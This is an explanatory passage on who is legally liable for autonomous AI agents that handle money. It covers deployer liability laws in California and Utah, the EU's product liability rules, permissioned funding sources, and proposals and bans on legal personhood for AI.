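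### Making the deployer pay

Knowing who deployed an agent is of limited use unless that person is liable for what it does. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Utah passed a narrower rule for consumer protection in 2024. Neither law makes a defendant automatically liable. A California victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

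Holding the deployer responsible makes sense in most cases, because the deployer chooses the agent's goal, decides how much money it gets and can set a spending policy or buy insurance. Strict liability would go further by removing the need to prove carelessness, which would help victims who have no access to the agent's prompts or logs. But if it also covered everyone who wrote part of the software, a volunteer who published a useful tool could owe money for a stranger's fraud. FinCEN's distinction between creating an application and deploying it seems a better place to draw the line, at least when the developer neither runs the agent nor shares its profits.

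The EU is extending strict liability for defective products to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its new Product Liability Directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A customer whose agent pays a thief would therefore need some other claim, such as breach of contract. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

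Businesses can avoid some of these problems by never giving the agent money of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that an agent needs permission to spend, while the company's treasury keeps the funds and decides on limits, recipients and purposes. The company still owns the money and clearly owes the bills. This is sensible for a firm that wants software to pay its suppliers, but it doesn't address cases where a developer wants the agent to be independent.

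### Could the agent itself be liable?

Some people have proposed giving such an agent legal personality, so that it could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Companies already have legal personality without being conscious. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, along with compulsory insurance. By 2020 the Parliament had turned against the idea and said that AI systems have no legal personality.

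A court could order payment to a victim from the agent's own assets, but the agent may not have enough. If it has $5,000 and causes a loss of $100,000, its victims recover at most 5%, while the developer keeps whatever the agent paid it earlier. An agent also has no directors whom a court could threaten with fines or prison, as it could a company's. Compulsory insurance would help, but before covering an agent, an insurer would probably want a person to deal with and a way to stop the agent.

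Several US states have barred AI from legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts, and make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. These measures prevent developers from avoiding liability by blaming the agent, but they can't stop a program from controlling a private key.

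The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that US company law might allow a limited liability company to continue without any human members, under an agreement that ties its actions to a program. The company would be the legal person, but the program would in effect control it. Andy Ayrey plans a more conventional arrangement for the bot Truth Terminal, in which a non-profit would own the bot's assets and people would remain in charge.

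Without such a company, it is unclear who, if anyone, owns an agent's money. If the agent cannot legally own it, the person who deployed the agent may have the best claim, even without the key to the wallet. But by claiming the money, that person would also give the agent's creditors someone to sue.
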